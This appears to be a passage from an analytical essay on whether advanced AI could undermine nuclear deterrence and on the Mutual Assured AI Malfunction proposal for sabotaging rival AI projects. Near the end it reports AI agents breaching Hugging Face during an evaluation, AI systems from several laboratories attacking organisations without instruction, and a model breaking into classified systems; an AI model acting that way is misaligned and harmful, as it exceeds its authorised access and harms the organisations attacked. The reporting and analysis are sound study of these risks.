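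Submarine builders could not respond quickly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the American Columbia class as an example. Construction of the first boat formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is due to serve until late in the century. A navy can't make a finished hull much quieter, but it can change patrol routes and deploy decoys much sooner than it can build new submarines.

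The United States has held a temporary advantage before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, its navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean. Pimpale writes that by the 1980s the Americans could track almost all the Soviet missile submarines, though Winter-Levy says this never came close to allowing a splendid first strike. The Soviet Union eventually adapted, but slowly, which suggests that a government can be exposed for years before it fixes the problem.

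Mobile launchers are large trucks that carry nuclear missiles. Russia and China have them, but the United States, Britain and France do not. AI is much better suited to finding trucks in a mass of satellite images than to finding submarines. Intelligence agencies already collect more data than their analysts can read, and pictures of the launchers from public parades can be used to train the AI. By narrowing the area where a launcher might be, AI would reduce the number of warheads an attacker needed to destroy it.

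Crews can protect mobile launchers cheaply by hiding them under bridges and in tunnels, covering roads with netting, building decoys and driving faster. On open ground, the area an attacker must search grows with the square of the distance the launcher could have travelled since it was last seen. Doubling the launcher's speed, which requires no advanced technology, therefore quadruples that area. In a crisis, the rival could also attack the attacker's satellites, though this would be highly provocative.

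These measures help only if the launchers are out of their bases. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale notes that Russia and China normally keep them in garrison in peacetime, where they are easy targets. He therefore considers an attack "out of the blue" the most feasible, since an attacker would need to find only the few submarines at sea. A rival could make such an attack harder by keeping more of its forces on patrol all the time, though this would cost more and increase the risk of accidents.

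**Silos** are easy to find, so their safety depends on how hard they are to destroy. A warhead has to land almost on top of one to destroy it. Pimpale cites a 2017 study by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who found that modern missiles are much more accurate than Cold War missiles. AI might improve guidance further, reducing the average error to only metres.

Greater accuracy would also allow smaller warheads with little or no fallout. Pimpale estimates that this could reduce a disarming strike's death toll from millions to tens of thousands, which he thinks would weaken the moral restraint on leaders. The low figure requires nearly everything to go right, because if even one submarine survived and retaliated, the deaths on both sides could again run into millions.

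Missiles in silos are the quickest to launch, and the orders to fire them are the hardest to disrupt. A rival that detects an incoming attack could fire them before the warheads land, a policy called launch on warning. Pimpale thinks fast-arriving missiles could reach their targets in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least fifteen to assess a warning and respond. If so, silo missiles would add little to deterrence by themselves, and the rival would depend on its other forces.

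### Cutting command and communications

An attacker might block the order to use nuclear weapons without destroying the weapons themselves. The American nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, including warning satellites, radars, command centres and radio links. Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the most likely way for AI to weaken such a system and the hardest part of the problem to assess from outside. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that AI could pose new threats to command and control.

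Nuclear powers have built their command networks to survive damage. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, too deep for a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon to destroy. Command aircraft are hard to track because the Earth's curvature limits the range of radar. States also run separate networks on different frequencies and software, and they can disconnect the most important equipment from other networks. Fearon suggests adding printed tables of random codes that only the sender and the receiver hold.

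Hackers could still help the attacker by delaying a response. An hour's delay would give the attacker longer to hunt down mobile launchers and submarines, so it would no longer need to hit everything at once. Pimpale thinks hackers are unlikely to break into launch-on-warning systems outright, but that they could use AI that finds software flaws to confuse the systems or make their operators doubt what they see.

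Disrupting the network would not remove the weapons, however, and some states have made plans so that their forces could act without their leaders. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the leadership, although experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service.

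### Intercepting what survives

If an attacker had already destroyed most of its rival's weapons, its missile shield would only have to stop the rest, which is why Pimpale says missile defence makes the whole scheme viable. In the example of 100 targets, suppose each is a single missile that the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying. A shield that stopped 90% of any survivors would raise the chance of escaping retaliation completely from 37% to 90%.

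A surviving submarine would be much harder to deal with. If it launched 200 warheads and the shield had a 99% chance of stopping each one, two would get through on average, and the chance of stopping all of them would be about 13%.

Defenders have at most about half an hour to detect a land-based missile launched from Russia or China, then track and hit objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound. By Pimpale's count, the United States has 44 interceptors for this, each with a 55% chance of success. If it fired four at each warhead, it could target only 11 warheads and would have about a 63% chance of stopping them all, assuming that each interceptor's success is independent of the others'. Winter-Levy cites an estimate that an American system costing about $3.5 trillion over 20 years might block North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

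AI could help predict a missile's path, distinguish warheads from decoys and design lighter interceptors. An adversary could respond by hiding what its decoys look like, or by staging misleading missile tests to spoil the data the defence learns from.

Cost has been the other obstacle. The *cost-exchange ratio* is the amount one side must spend to neutralise each dollar the other spends on weapons. In Pimpale's example, each additional nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. The defender must spend ten dollars for every dollar spent on missiles, so the side with the missiles can afford to overwhelm the defences. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the defender would need to spend only ten cents for every dollar spent on missiles.

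The new ratio would hold only if one interceptor were enough for each missile. At $100,000 per interceptor, the defence would break even using ten per missile, but it could need more because a missile can release several warheads and many cheap decoys. A defence in orbit needs far more interceptors, because most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth when a missile takes off. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that it would take more than 1,600 orbiting interceptors to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. At Pimpale's lower price, 1,600 would cost $160 million.

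The same 1,600 interceptors could defend against a single missile launched from any of many places, so the comparison is unfair to the defence unless the rival launches many missiles together. Pimpale envisages about 100,000 interceptors in space and thousands on the ground. If the number needed grew in proportion to the number of missiles, the interceptors in space could stop about 60 missiles like the Hwasong-18 launched from one area at once. That might be enough after a very successful first strike, but far too few against an intact Russian or Chinese arsenal.

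Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might produce superweapons, including a shield that ends a rival's ability to strike back. But even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to travel thousands of miles. A desperate state could also smuggle weapons into its enemy's territory in advance and hide them there. Fearon compares this possibility to the drug trade, which persists despite great efforts to stop it.

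### Pimpale's case for the mid-2030s

Pimpale argues that nuclear arsenals have been safe because the technology to defeat them costs too much, not because physics rules it out. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI will be able to do much of the engineering and paperwork that make military equipment expensive. A state with a large AI lead could then build satellite networks, underwater drones, accurate missiles and a missile shield at the same time, while its rival still paid the old prices for countermeasures. He estimates that the leader would need two to five years to gain the ability to disarm its rival once its AI lead was large enough.

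He thinks only the United States and China could attempt this, and he does not predict which would be ahead. He treats Russia only as a possible target because it lacks a significant AI industry. He is arguing about what is technically possible, not forecasting that either government would attack. A leader could build its forces openly and hope that the rival would give in without a war. It could also build them in secret so that the rival had no time to react, but that plan might collapse if spies discovered it.

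His evidence about costs comes from the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28% to 48% of their money on research and development and 21% to 22% on administration, sales and legal work. The remaining 31% to 51% pays for building and launching rockets, so if AI made everything else free, costs would fall to about a third to a half of their present level.

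Pimpale thinks a tenfold cost reduction is possible, but it would also require AI to remove about 70% to 80% of the cost of building and launching. He argues that much of this cost is hidden office work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to measure which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand, so large savings are plausible for some components. But a tenfold reduction would only bring the $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the price of the missile, and the reversal in his example needs a hundredfold reduction.

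Pimpale's scenario also depends on the rival's costs staying the same. If both sides' costs fell tenfold, the ratio between them would not change. Chinese AI companies are only months behind American ones, so China would probably have most of the same savings soon afterwards, unless progress accelerated enough to turn those months into a wide capability gap. The scenario therefore threatens parity only if parity has already ended for some other reason.

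Fearon reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that to undo the effects of nuclear weapons, AI would have to allow either a reliable disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence, and he finds neither likely against a state that has arranged its forces well. He objects to debates in which one side may credit AI with any power the laws of physics allow, because no policy could protect against every imaginable threat. Missing information also limits AI, which can't predict a decision that a general makes by tossing a coin in private. A rival could use such randomness to choose its patrol routes.

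Fearon cites an even stronger claim by Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND. Geist argues from theoretical computer science that it may be impossible for any computer to combine sensor data well enough for a splendid first strike, because too much of the necessary information is missing. Winter-Levy, who shares many of Fearon's doubts, says he would not necessarily go that far. Geist's claim concerns near-certain success, so it is less reassuring if an attacker would accept some damage.

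Coates doubts that a state could meet the technical conditions for a decisive advantage, which also supports the sceptics. But the work is unpublished, and Patell and Guest do not set out its reasoning, so this is an expert's judgement that others cannot yet check.

Pimpale and his critics disagree most about which state would adapt faster. Pimpale concedes that keeping the ability to retaliate is usually easier than defending against missiles, but he expects the state with better AI to answer each countermeasure before its rival can invent another. Winter-Levy and Lalwani reply that many countermeasures, such as netting, decoys and faster trucks, do not need advanced technology, and that the attacker has to defeat all of them at once. On present evidence, the critics have the better case where the rival has submarines at sea and AI not far behind the leader's. Pimpale's case is stronger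 where the rival has few submarines, little AI and forces that normally stay in their bases.

### Years of building or a sudden breakthrough

Even if a leader could disarm a rival after years of preparation, the rival might have time to respond first. Winter-Levy compares how quickly AI progress turns into a military advantage with how quickly threatened states adapt. If the advantage comes faster than they adapt, a temporary "window" of vulnerability opens, and an attacker might be tempted to strike before it closes.

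The rival would see much of the threat coming over several years. An attacker could hardly hide oceans full of sensors and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, although it might disguise their purpose. The Trump administration estimated that Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, would take three years to build, which *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers generous. In that time the rival could add warheads and launchers, or make its existing forces harder to find. Keeping this up against a much richer attacker would be expensive, but the rival need not match the attacker's spending as long as decoys remain cheaper than sensors.

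A fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months, would leave a defender less time to adapt. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* warns that a defender might be unable to keep up if AI sped up science while submarines and missiles still took decades to replace. Breakthroughs that need only software could also be invisible to rivals. If an American AI system suddenly became much better at reading satellite images that the United States already had, China might not know that its mobile launchers had become easier to find.

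A very capable AI system might analyse existing data or break into a network within days, but an attacker would still need factories, launch sites and time to build and deploy satellites, underwater drones and interceptors. A state that kept most of its weapons in silos and garrisons would therefore be in the most danger in a sudden takeoff. It could reduce that danger within days by dispersing its launchers and sending more submarines to sea, if it recognised the danger in time.

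The leader's own government might also be slow to adopt new technology. Adoption usually requires testing, training and changes in military plans, and Winter-Levy expects these to take longer when a mistake could mean nuclear war. But he and Lalwani say a fast takeoff could change their conclusion about deterrence, and they urge governments to prepare for one even if they think it unlikely.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons mainly buy time, and that their value depends on whether a state can use that time to improve its AI and its forces. The post says China is probably safe, because it has its own AI industry and could strengthen its arsenal quickly enough to keep an attacker uncertain. It says Russia could fall so far behind economically that its government would eventually collapse without a war. Smaller nuclear powers would be the easiest to disarm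 or coerce, according to the post, because they have fewer warheads and depend more on trade.

### What a surviving deterrent protects

A state that keeps its ability to retaliate may still lose influence. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the prize. He says a serious conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so how much each side cares matters at least as much as its strength. A weaker state can outbid a stronger one over its own survival, but probably not over a distant ally or a disputed reef.

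Goldstein and Salib argue that a United States that lost the AI race but kept its nuclear arsenal would have much less power to intervene around the world, for example against Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, but could still deter an invasion of its own territory. Under the security-only standard, deterring invasion matters far more than intervening abroad, although allies that rely on American protection might suffer.

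A patient leader could also make a series of small demands, none of them worth a nuclear war. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a scenario in which the leader combines these demands with propaganda and deniable attacks on the rival's industry. But nobody can reliably predict which demand will provoke a nuclear response, and a leader that misjudged could start the war it was trying to avoid. This risk gives the weaker state some protection even against gradual pressure.

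### How fear can shorten launch decisions

A government that believes a rival may soon be able to disarm it might adopt launch on warning, whether or not the belief is true. It might also let commanders fire without waiting for the president, a practice called pre-delegation. Goldstein and Salib add that more countries might build dead-hand systems, which launch automatically unless someone regularly stops them. Each of these measures makes a disarming strike less likely to work and an accidental nuclear war more likely.

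The danger of such haste was clear in 1983, when a Soviet warning system falsely reported an incoming American attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned and reported a fault. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, cites the case in discussing automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much. AI warning systems would have to learn from simulated attacks because there are almost no real ones, and a future officer who trusted them might not question a false alarm. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also predicts that automated warfare will leave less time for decisions in a crisis, and raises the possibility that governments will let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

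The same article in the Texas National Security Review gives reasons to think these risks are exaggerated. Militaries want equipment that works and test it strictly. Leaders want to keep control over escalation, so they have little reason to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war. In 2022 the United States committed to keeping a human involved in every action critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use, and in 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons. But governments made these commitments when they were fairly confident that their forces would survive. The article's central argument is that states will take more dangerous risks with AI as that confidence falls.

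A government can roughly compare the danger of accidental nuclear war with the danger of a disarming attack. Suppose a policy of launching within minutes adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of accidental nuclear war each year, or about 3% over 30 years. If the two kinds of war would be equally bad, the policy makes citizens safer only if it lowers the yearly chance of a disarming attack by more than 1 in 1,000. If Fearon is right that such an attack is unlikely, the policy would probably fail this test.

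Fearon thinks a nuclear first strike is more likely to come from mutual fear in a crisis, or at the start of a war, than from a calm decision to disarm a rival. If each side thinks the other might strike first, even a small improvement in either side's ability to find the other's weapons gives both a reason to strike quickly. Pruet and colleagues argue that a state is less likely to take pre-emptive action if it believes it has time to respond to an AI breakthrough. A government that trusts its submarines to survive can wait for the first reports of damage before deciding whether an alarm is real.

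## Sabotage of a rival's AI programme

A state that fears its rival's AI could attack the AI programme itself, well before the rival had built the sensors and interceptors that a disarming strike would need. A state that is behind might halt the leader's programme to restore parity, while the leader might halt its followers' programmes to make its lead permanent. Most of the debate concerns sabotage of the leader, because in March 2025 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that the threat of sabotage could deter every state from bidding for dominance.

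### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a state has two causes for alarm when a rival approaches superintelligence. The rival may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and the system may endanger everyone if it doesn't. In either case, the threatened state has reason to disable the project before it succeeds, and a government that expects this has less reason to start one. Hendrycks and colleagues call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the stand-off between nuclear powers that both have second-strike capability.

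The threatened actions form an escalation ladder, a sequence of increasingly severe steps that gives the other side a chance to back down after each one. Espionage comes first, then covert sabotage of the computing runs that train new models, then open cyberattacks, with physical attacks on data centres as a last resort. Attacks on targets unrelated to AI are a further step beyond these. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that the idea is appealing because mutual deterrence would make both sides slow down, whereas a race makes them speed up.

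MAIM only partly resembles nuclear deterrence, because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state using MAIM threatens to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They hope it would delay a bid for superintelligence for some years, until states could move to arrangements that are easier to verify.

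Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy, and they think the world is already approaching that condition. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise treats a "Threat of Sabotage" regime as a possible default. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments make the situation safer by discussing where the limits lie, building data centres far from cities and agreeing to inspections.

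For the threat to keep two states level, four conditions have to hold:

- Each state can see how far the other has got.
- Each knows which developments would provoke an attack.
- Each can do damage that lasts long enough to matter.
- Each can do that damage without starting a general war.

### Seeing the rival's progress

Hendrycks and Khoja think states are well placed to watch one another's AI programmes. Intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology even when little is at stake, and security at most laboratories is "remarkably lax". The data centres that train the best models are also so large and give off so much heat that companies can't easily put them underground.

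In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that spies can track a rival's progress well enough by counting chips and data centres, because progress also comes from better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data. DeepSeek developed its R1 model with much less infrastructure than American companies needed, which surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. A software intelligence explosion, which needs no new hardware, would be even harder to notice.

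Arnold adds that spies would have to cover at least a dozen American laboratories, many with several sites. Their work could raise tensions, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can usually also steal its methods. The rival can't tell which the agent intends to do. A state that wanted to avoid sabotage would also have good reason to hide its progress or spread false reports about it.

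Arnold thinks China can currently monitor its rival's AI work more easily than the United States can, because American laboratories guard their secrets badly, while Chinese companies have close ties to a government that can watch its own citizens freely. Chinese companies partly offset this advantage by publishing the weights of many of their models, but China, though behind, probably still knows more about American work than the United States knows about China's. This helps China judge when to act against an American project and leaves Washington uncertain about any secret Chinese one.

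The first superintelligent system would probably leave no trace comparable to that of a nuclear test, and experts might argue for months about whether it counted as superintelligent. American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, according to an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Even then, some senior American officials refused to believe that their monopoly had ended until they saw further evidence.

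Even a fairly reliable intelligence agency would raise many false alarms if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of making a bid in a given year, and the agency would notice 90% of real bids but raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. The chance of a correct alarm is then 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5%, and the chance of a false one is 0.95 × 0.1, or 9.5%. About two alarms in three would be false, and acting on a false alarm would mean attacking a rival that had made no bid.

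Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility into a rival's AI programme makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that a frightened government could misjudge its rival under any policy. But MAIM still adds danger unless governments would resort to sabotage anyway. If they would otherwise respond to a false alarm by spending more on their own AI, a doctrine of sabotage makes the same mistake much more dangerous.

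### Where the red line lies

A red line is the act that triggers the threatened response. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis draws on standard work on deterrence to argue that MAIM's red lines must meet three conditions. A rival must be unable to reach the forbidden outcome without crossing the line, and the deterring state must be able to detect a crossing and explain in advance what counts as one.

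Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line for sabotage at thousands of AI systems carrying out AI research with no human involvement, which he calls an intelligence recursion. He expects a recursion to take months, leaving rivals time to notice and disrupt it. Abecassis thinks this line comes too late, because a company that uses AI to write most of its software is close to automating its research, and a decisive weapon might follow quickly.

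He also expects "salami slicing", in which a state advances by steps too small for any one of them to justify an attack. AI developers automate research a little at a time, so there would be no single day on which a state clearly crossed a line. Even the developers can't predict exactly what a new model will be able to do, and better tools and further training can make it much more capable after its main training run. A foreign government would have to judge a rival's progress with less information than the developers have.

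Whether a rival could respond in time depends heavily on how fast the recursion is, which is disputed. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, while Abecassis takes seriously the possibility that it would be too fast for rivals to respond. If capability follows the accelerating path 24/(24 − t), with t in months, a four-month lead grows from a twofold gap to a fivefold one in three months. A rival that waited for a twofold gap would have about three months to confirm what was happening, decide what to do and attack before the gap became fivefold. That might be enough, but false alarms make it hard to decide quickly and correctly. If Ord is right that training times set a minimum length for each generation of AI, a recursion of only days is unlikely.

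Abecassis would move the red line much earlier, to making advanced chips or concentrating computing power in large data centres. Both are far easier to see than a change in how a laboratory does its research. But a line drawn there would also hold back useful AI, which MAIM's supporters hope to keep developing.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. In the IAPS essay, Oscar Delaney gives the similar example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none would.

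These examples show that a vague line can deter, but both sides recognise a blackout or a jet in foreign airspace when it happens. A laboratory that hands another tenth of its research to AI may not think it has done anything a foreign government could object to. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work, and they propose continuing talks to settle what each side would regard as dangerous.

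Hendrycks and Khoja say that if talks fail, the first mild attacks would serve as a warning that the rival had crossed a line. This is hard to reconcile with their reply to Wildeford and Delaney, who object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that advanced AI could make cyberattacks very hard to trace. Hendrycks and Khoja argue there that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, since fear of sabotage deters a state regardless of who carries it out. This is true of sabotage that simply stops a project, but an attack meant as a warning works only if the target knows that it was attacked and by whom.

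### Whether the damage would last

Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which convinces a rival that its plan would fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that retaliation would outweigh the gains from success. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) begins as denial, so it depends on whether sabotage can stop an AI project.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage can stop a rival's AI programme. A state could rebuild destroyed data centres, move training to other sites, spread it across many places or put it underground. Abecassis says that developers watch training runs closely and can go back to the last good copy if something goes wrong. He cites Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. The attack succeeded, but it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI companies use different equipment from one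 another and run it separately, and an operator who notices an attack can turn off the power. In war games based on two scenarios, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, Abecassis has often watched the American and Chinese teams sabotage each other's projects. Both sides slowed down, but neither stopped. He acknowledges that this is a limited sample.

Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could block the hardware supply chain for months or years. They add that protecting a project against every kind of attack would take time and money away from research. Both points are plausible, but a blockade would also harm the attacker if it depended on the same Taiwanese factories as its rival.

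Abecassis's objection is strongest if the aim is to prevent superintelligence altogether. Restoring parity takes much less sabotage. A follower that is four months behind draws level if it keeps working while sabotage stops the leader's work for four months. Continual sabotage could close the gap more slowly. A leader that lost a fifth of its progress each month would lose a seven-month lead in 35 months. If sabotage set both sides back equally, as in the war games, the gap would stay the same.

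Stealing the leader's model weights might close the gap between two rival states faster than damaging its AI programme. One of MAIM's defenders, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggested that such theft is arguably a maiming attack too, because it narrows the gap. Theft also leaves the leader's data centres intact, so it is less likely to provoke a war. A follower with good spies and enough chips might therefore never need to escalate to more severe attacks.

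Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, that a state that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme an enemy destroys, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid an attack. This is a serious problem if the threat covers all advanced AI, but less so if it covers only recursive self-improvement. A state could then comply and keep the rest of its AI industry, whereas if it did not, it could lose data centres that also served ordinary customers.

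Hendrycks and Khoja similarly argue that the threat of sabotage could push a determined state towards safer methods and force it to spend on protection, even if it never gave up. This answers Rehman and colleagues' objection as long as the attacker can tell a recursion from ordinary work.

### What AI hacking tests show

AI could make sabotage easier by doing the hacking. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own assessment, GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. According to *What Big Tech refused to learn from Bob and Alice* in The New Indian Express, a model at this level can find previously unknown security holes, even in well-defended systems, and exploit them without step-by-step human direction.

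GLM-5.2 was about seven months behind American models on cyber ranges, the simulated networks on which the UK AI Security Institute tests models. A follower therefore gets hacking tools similar to the leader's some months later.

Some evidence comes from outside cyber ranges. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* quotes General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency, as saying that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours". The quotation deserves caution because it is second-hand and the article argues for a ban. If accurate, it is more worrying than any result on a range. In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, taking full control of one server and reaching private data. This was a serious breach, but the agents did not come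 close to destroying the company's hardware.

Disabling a state's AI industry would be much harder than completing a cyber range. The British ranges have no active defenders, whereas companies under attack would cut connections, call in the government and warn one another. An attacker would have to break into many separate networks at about the same time, before the first breach alerted the other companies. It would also have to do lasting harm, not merely gain access.

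An attack that took half of a country's AI computing offline for three months would be an extraordinary achievement, but the country would lose only six weeks' worth of computing. If progress fell in proportion, the attack would erase about a quarter of a six-month lead.

AI also helps defenders find and repair flaws. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) reports that AI has traditionally done more to help defenders cope with the number of systems they must protect, but warns that frontier models may now favour attackers. If so, a follower's threat to disrupt the leader becomes more believable for a time. But the leader would also have better hacking tools, making it better able to attack the follower.

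### Avoiding general war

An attack that would work could still be too dangerous to carry out. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also doubts that any government would have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war. In the earlier commentary, he and his RAND colleagues warned that each side would watch the other so anxiously that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

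Wildeford and Delaney point out that the threat of sabotage can itself be deterred. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders could reasonably prefer some risk of American dominance to that risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite this kind of American warning as evidence that ambiguous threats work. But if such a warning has protected the power grid, it may also protect American data centres from the sabotage that MAIM requires.

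Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the real aggressor is the state that bids for total dominance, and that sabotage in response would be self-defence. They admit that few governments see it this way now, but they expect attitudes to change, as they did with MAD, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. Attitudes would have to change before the crisis, because at present training a model is a normal commercial activity and bombing a data centre is an act of war. Under current attitudes, an attacker would find few allies and its victim would feel entitled to retaliate.

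Cyberattacks are less likely to start a war than bombs. Jacob Stokes's CNAS report on superpowers and AGI considers what the United States might do if China were ahead. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, he suggests trying sabotage first because it "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", and treats missiles and bombs as the final and most dangerous option. TechRadar adds that Iranian missiles have already hit Amazon Web Services data centres and knocked some American military capabilities offline. Those strikes show that data centres are vulnerable, but they are poor evidence that a nuclear power would tolerate a strike on its own territory.

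A state might still threaten a limited attack without being willing to fight a nuclear war. The strategist Thomas Schelling imagined two enemies in a room full of petrol, each holding matches. Neither can believably threaten to burn the room down, but each can act recklessly enough to make a fire more likely, and the other may give way to avoid it. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* applies this picture to the AI race in general. It fits sabotage well, since each escalation increases the risk of a war that neither side wants. But if a government uses that risk as a threat often enough, the war may eventually happen.

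AI systems could also start an escalation by themselves. Systems from several laboratories have attacked other organisations without being instructed to, and Britain's AI Security Institute accidentally launched an attack while testing a frontier model, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*. If an American system broke into a Chinese laboratory in this way, Beijing would have trouble telling the accident from a deliberate first attack.

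### Whether states would act this way

Delaney breaks the prediction into three premises and gives each a rough probability. He gives about a 70% chance that China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If they do, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25% for the whole prediction.

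Sabotage could be dangerous if it only partly succeeded. On the same figures, the chance that China sabotages American AI on this scale is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, and the chance that it does so without the United States backing down is 0.42 × 0.4, or about 17%. The second outcome does not have to mean war, since the United States might simply continue in better-protected data centres, but it would leave the two states in an unresolved confrontation. The estimates are one analyst's judgement, and they leave out the possibility that the threat alone works, so the chance that MAIM restrains the United States could be higher than 25%.

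There is little evidence that MAIM already describes the world. Mazarr finds that American leaders assume they can stay ahead, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts don't see a moment of decisive disadvantage approaching. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that current methods will lead to superintelligence. Abecassis asks why, apart from export controls, states are not already threatening or sabotaging one another's AI progress. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence analysts on both sides understand the stakes, and that agencies routinely prepare such operations. However, preparing an operation is much less risky than using it against a nuclear power.

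### When the leader is the saboteur

A leader has its own reasons for sabotage. On pimpale's working definition, a decisive advantage includes the ability to stop everyone else's progress, and hacking or bombing rival laboratories would be the most direct way to do that. Delaney lists interference with rivals' AI among the first things a state could do with a sufficiently large lead, and Arnold expects a dominant state to be able to limit or eliminate a rival's programme. Mazarr adds that a state could prevent an attack by its rivals if it reached superintelligence before they attacked. The threat of attack that is supposed to restrain the leader would therefore fail when the follower needed it most.

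An exchange of sabotage could also favour the leader. By Segal's figures, the United States has 75% of the world's AI computing power and China has 15%, a ratio of five to one. If each destroyed an equal amount of the other's, say a tenth of the world total, the ratio would rise to 65 to 5, or thirteen to one. If each destroyed an equal proportion, the ratio would not change, but China might take longer to recover because American export controls would make it harder to replace what it lost.

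China, as the follower, has some protection against sabotage. No attack on its data centres would remove the open-weight models that Chinese companies have already published. Its researchers would still know how to train new ones, and they could still learn from American products. China's laboratories are harder to infiltrate than American ones, and its nuclear weapons discourage attacks on its territory. To keep China behind, the United States would have to attack its AI industry repeatedly. Iran had no nuclear weapons to deter such a campaign, yet Hendrycks and Khoja described the American effort to stop its nuclear programme as ongoing.

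A leader only a few months ahead has little to gain from sabotage and much to lose, because its own data centres are large, easily found targets for retaliation. If accelerating AI progress widened the gap, the leader might be able to disable the follower's laboratories while protecting its own. The follower would have reason to act before that point, and might take even a minor American intrusion as a sign that it had been reached.

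### What sabotage would do to parity

If all four conditions held, the threat of sabotage would enforce parity even between states with unequal AI. A follower seven months behind could veto the leader's most dangerous projects, so the leader would gain little by starting one. However, the leader's government would have to accept that veto. MAIM's proponents describe it as "designed to maintain strategic advantage" in *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a version of the proposal for general readers in TIME. A Chinese government that believed this would have little reason to leave its own data centres exposed to sabotage.

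Partial success would be more dangerous. Suppose the follower can delay the leader by a few weeks, though doing so would cause a crisis, and expects to lose this ability once the leader has secured its laboratories and spread its training over more sites. The follower then has reason to attack soon. The leader, expecting this, has reason to disable the follower's hackers first or to hide its work, which would make the follower more suspicious. Arnold describes how such fears could reinforce each other until one side attacks only because it expects the other to.

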